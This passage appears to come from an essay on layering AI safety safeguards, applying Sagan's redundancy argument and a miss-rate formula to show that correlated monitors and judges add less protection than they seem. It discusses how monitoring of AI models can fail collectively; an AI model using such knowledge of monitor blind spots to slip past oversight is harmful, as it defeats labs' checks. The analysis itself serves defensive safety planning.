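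The political scientist Scott Sagan described a similar danger at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards, but Sagan warned that adding them could increase the risk. The extra guards might fail for the same reason as the original guards, each guard might relax because others were watching, and managers who felt safer might take more chances.

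All three could happen at an AI lab. For example, a lab that believed its three safeguards missed 0.1% of dangerous events might release a model it would have held back had it known the true figure was 5%. Extra guards may still be useful, but Sagan's argument shows that somebody has to check what they add.

It helps to check which failures each safeguard catches that the others miss. In Yang's study, an additional set of rules for cloud services cut the rule list's own misses by 20%. But every combination of three judges already caught everything the new rules caught, so the rules added no protection to those combinations. A lab that reported only the 20% improvement would have misled people about its overall safety, even though the figure was accurate.

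### Choosing the next measure

The value of a new safeguard depends on how it handles the cases that the existing ones miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed express this as a formula:

reduction in misses = p × (1 − q)

Here p is the share of dangerous events that the existing safeguards miss, and q is the share of those missed events that the new safeguard would also miss.

Suppose a lab's current safeguards miss 5% of dangerous events, and it can add one of two tools. Tool A misses 5% of all dangerous events, but 90% of those the current safeguards miss. Tool B misses 40% of all dangerous events, and its misses are unrelated to those of the current safeguards. Adding A reduces the miss rate to 4.5%, while adding B reduces it to 2%. B is the better choice unless it costs much more or raises far more false alarms, even though on its own it misses eight times as many events as A.

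Dung and Mai apply the same lesson to research funding, where they would often favour a technique that fails in unusual ways over a more reliable one that shares its weaknesses with existing methods. By this reasoning, a lab that already runs many behavioural tests would probably gain more from an outside evaluator that can publish its findings than from another behavioural test. A country whose AI rules change with each president would gain more from a statute than from another executive order.

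These judgments about policy are much rougher than Yang's measurements, because there is no comparable set of averted catastrophes to count. The formula also undervalues measures that depend on each other. Tools for verifying a slowdown don't slow anyone down by themselves, and an agreement that nobody can verify may soon collapse, so each could look almost worthless if governments judged them separately. In such cases, governments should compare whole packages. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the tools before there was any agreement to verify, which makes sense if the tools would make an agreement easier to reach.
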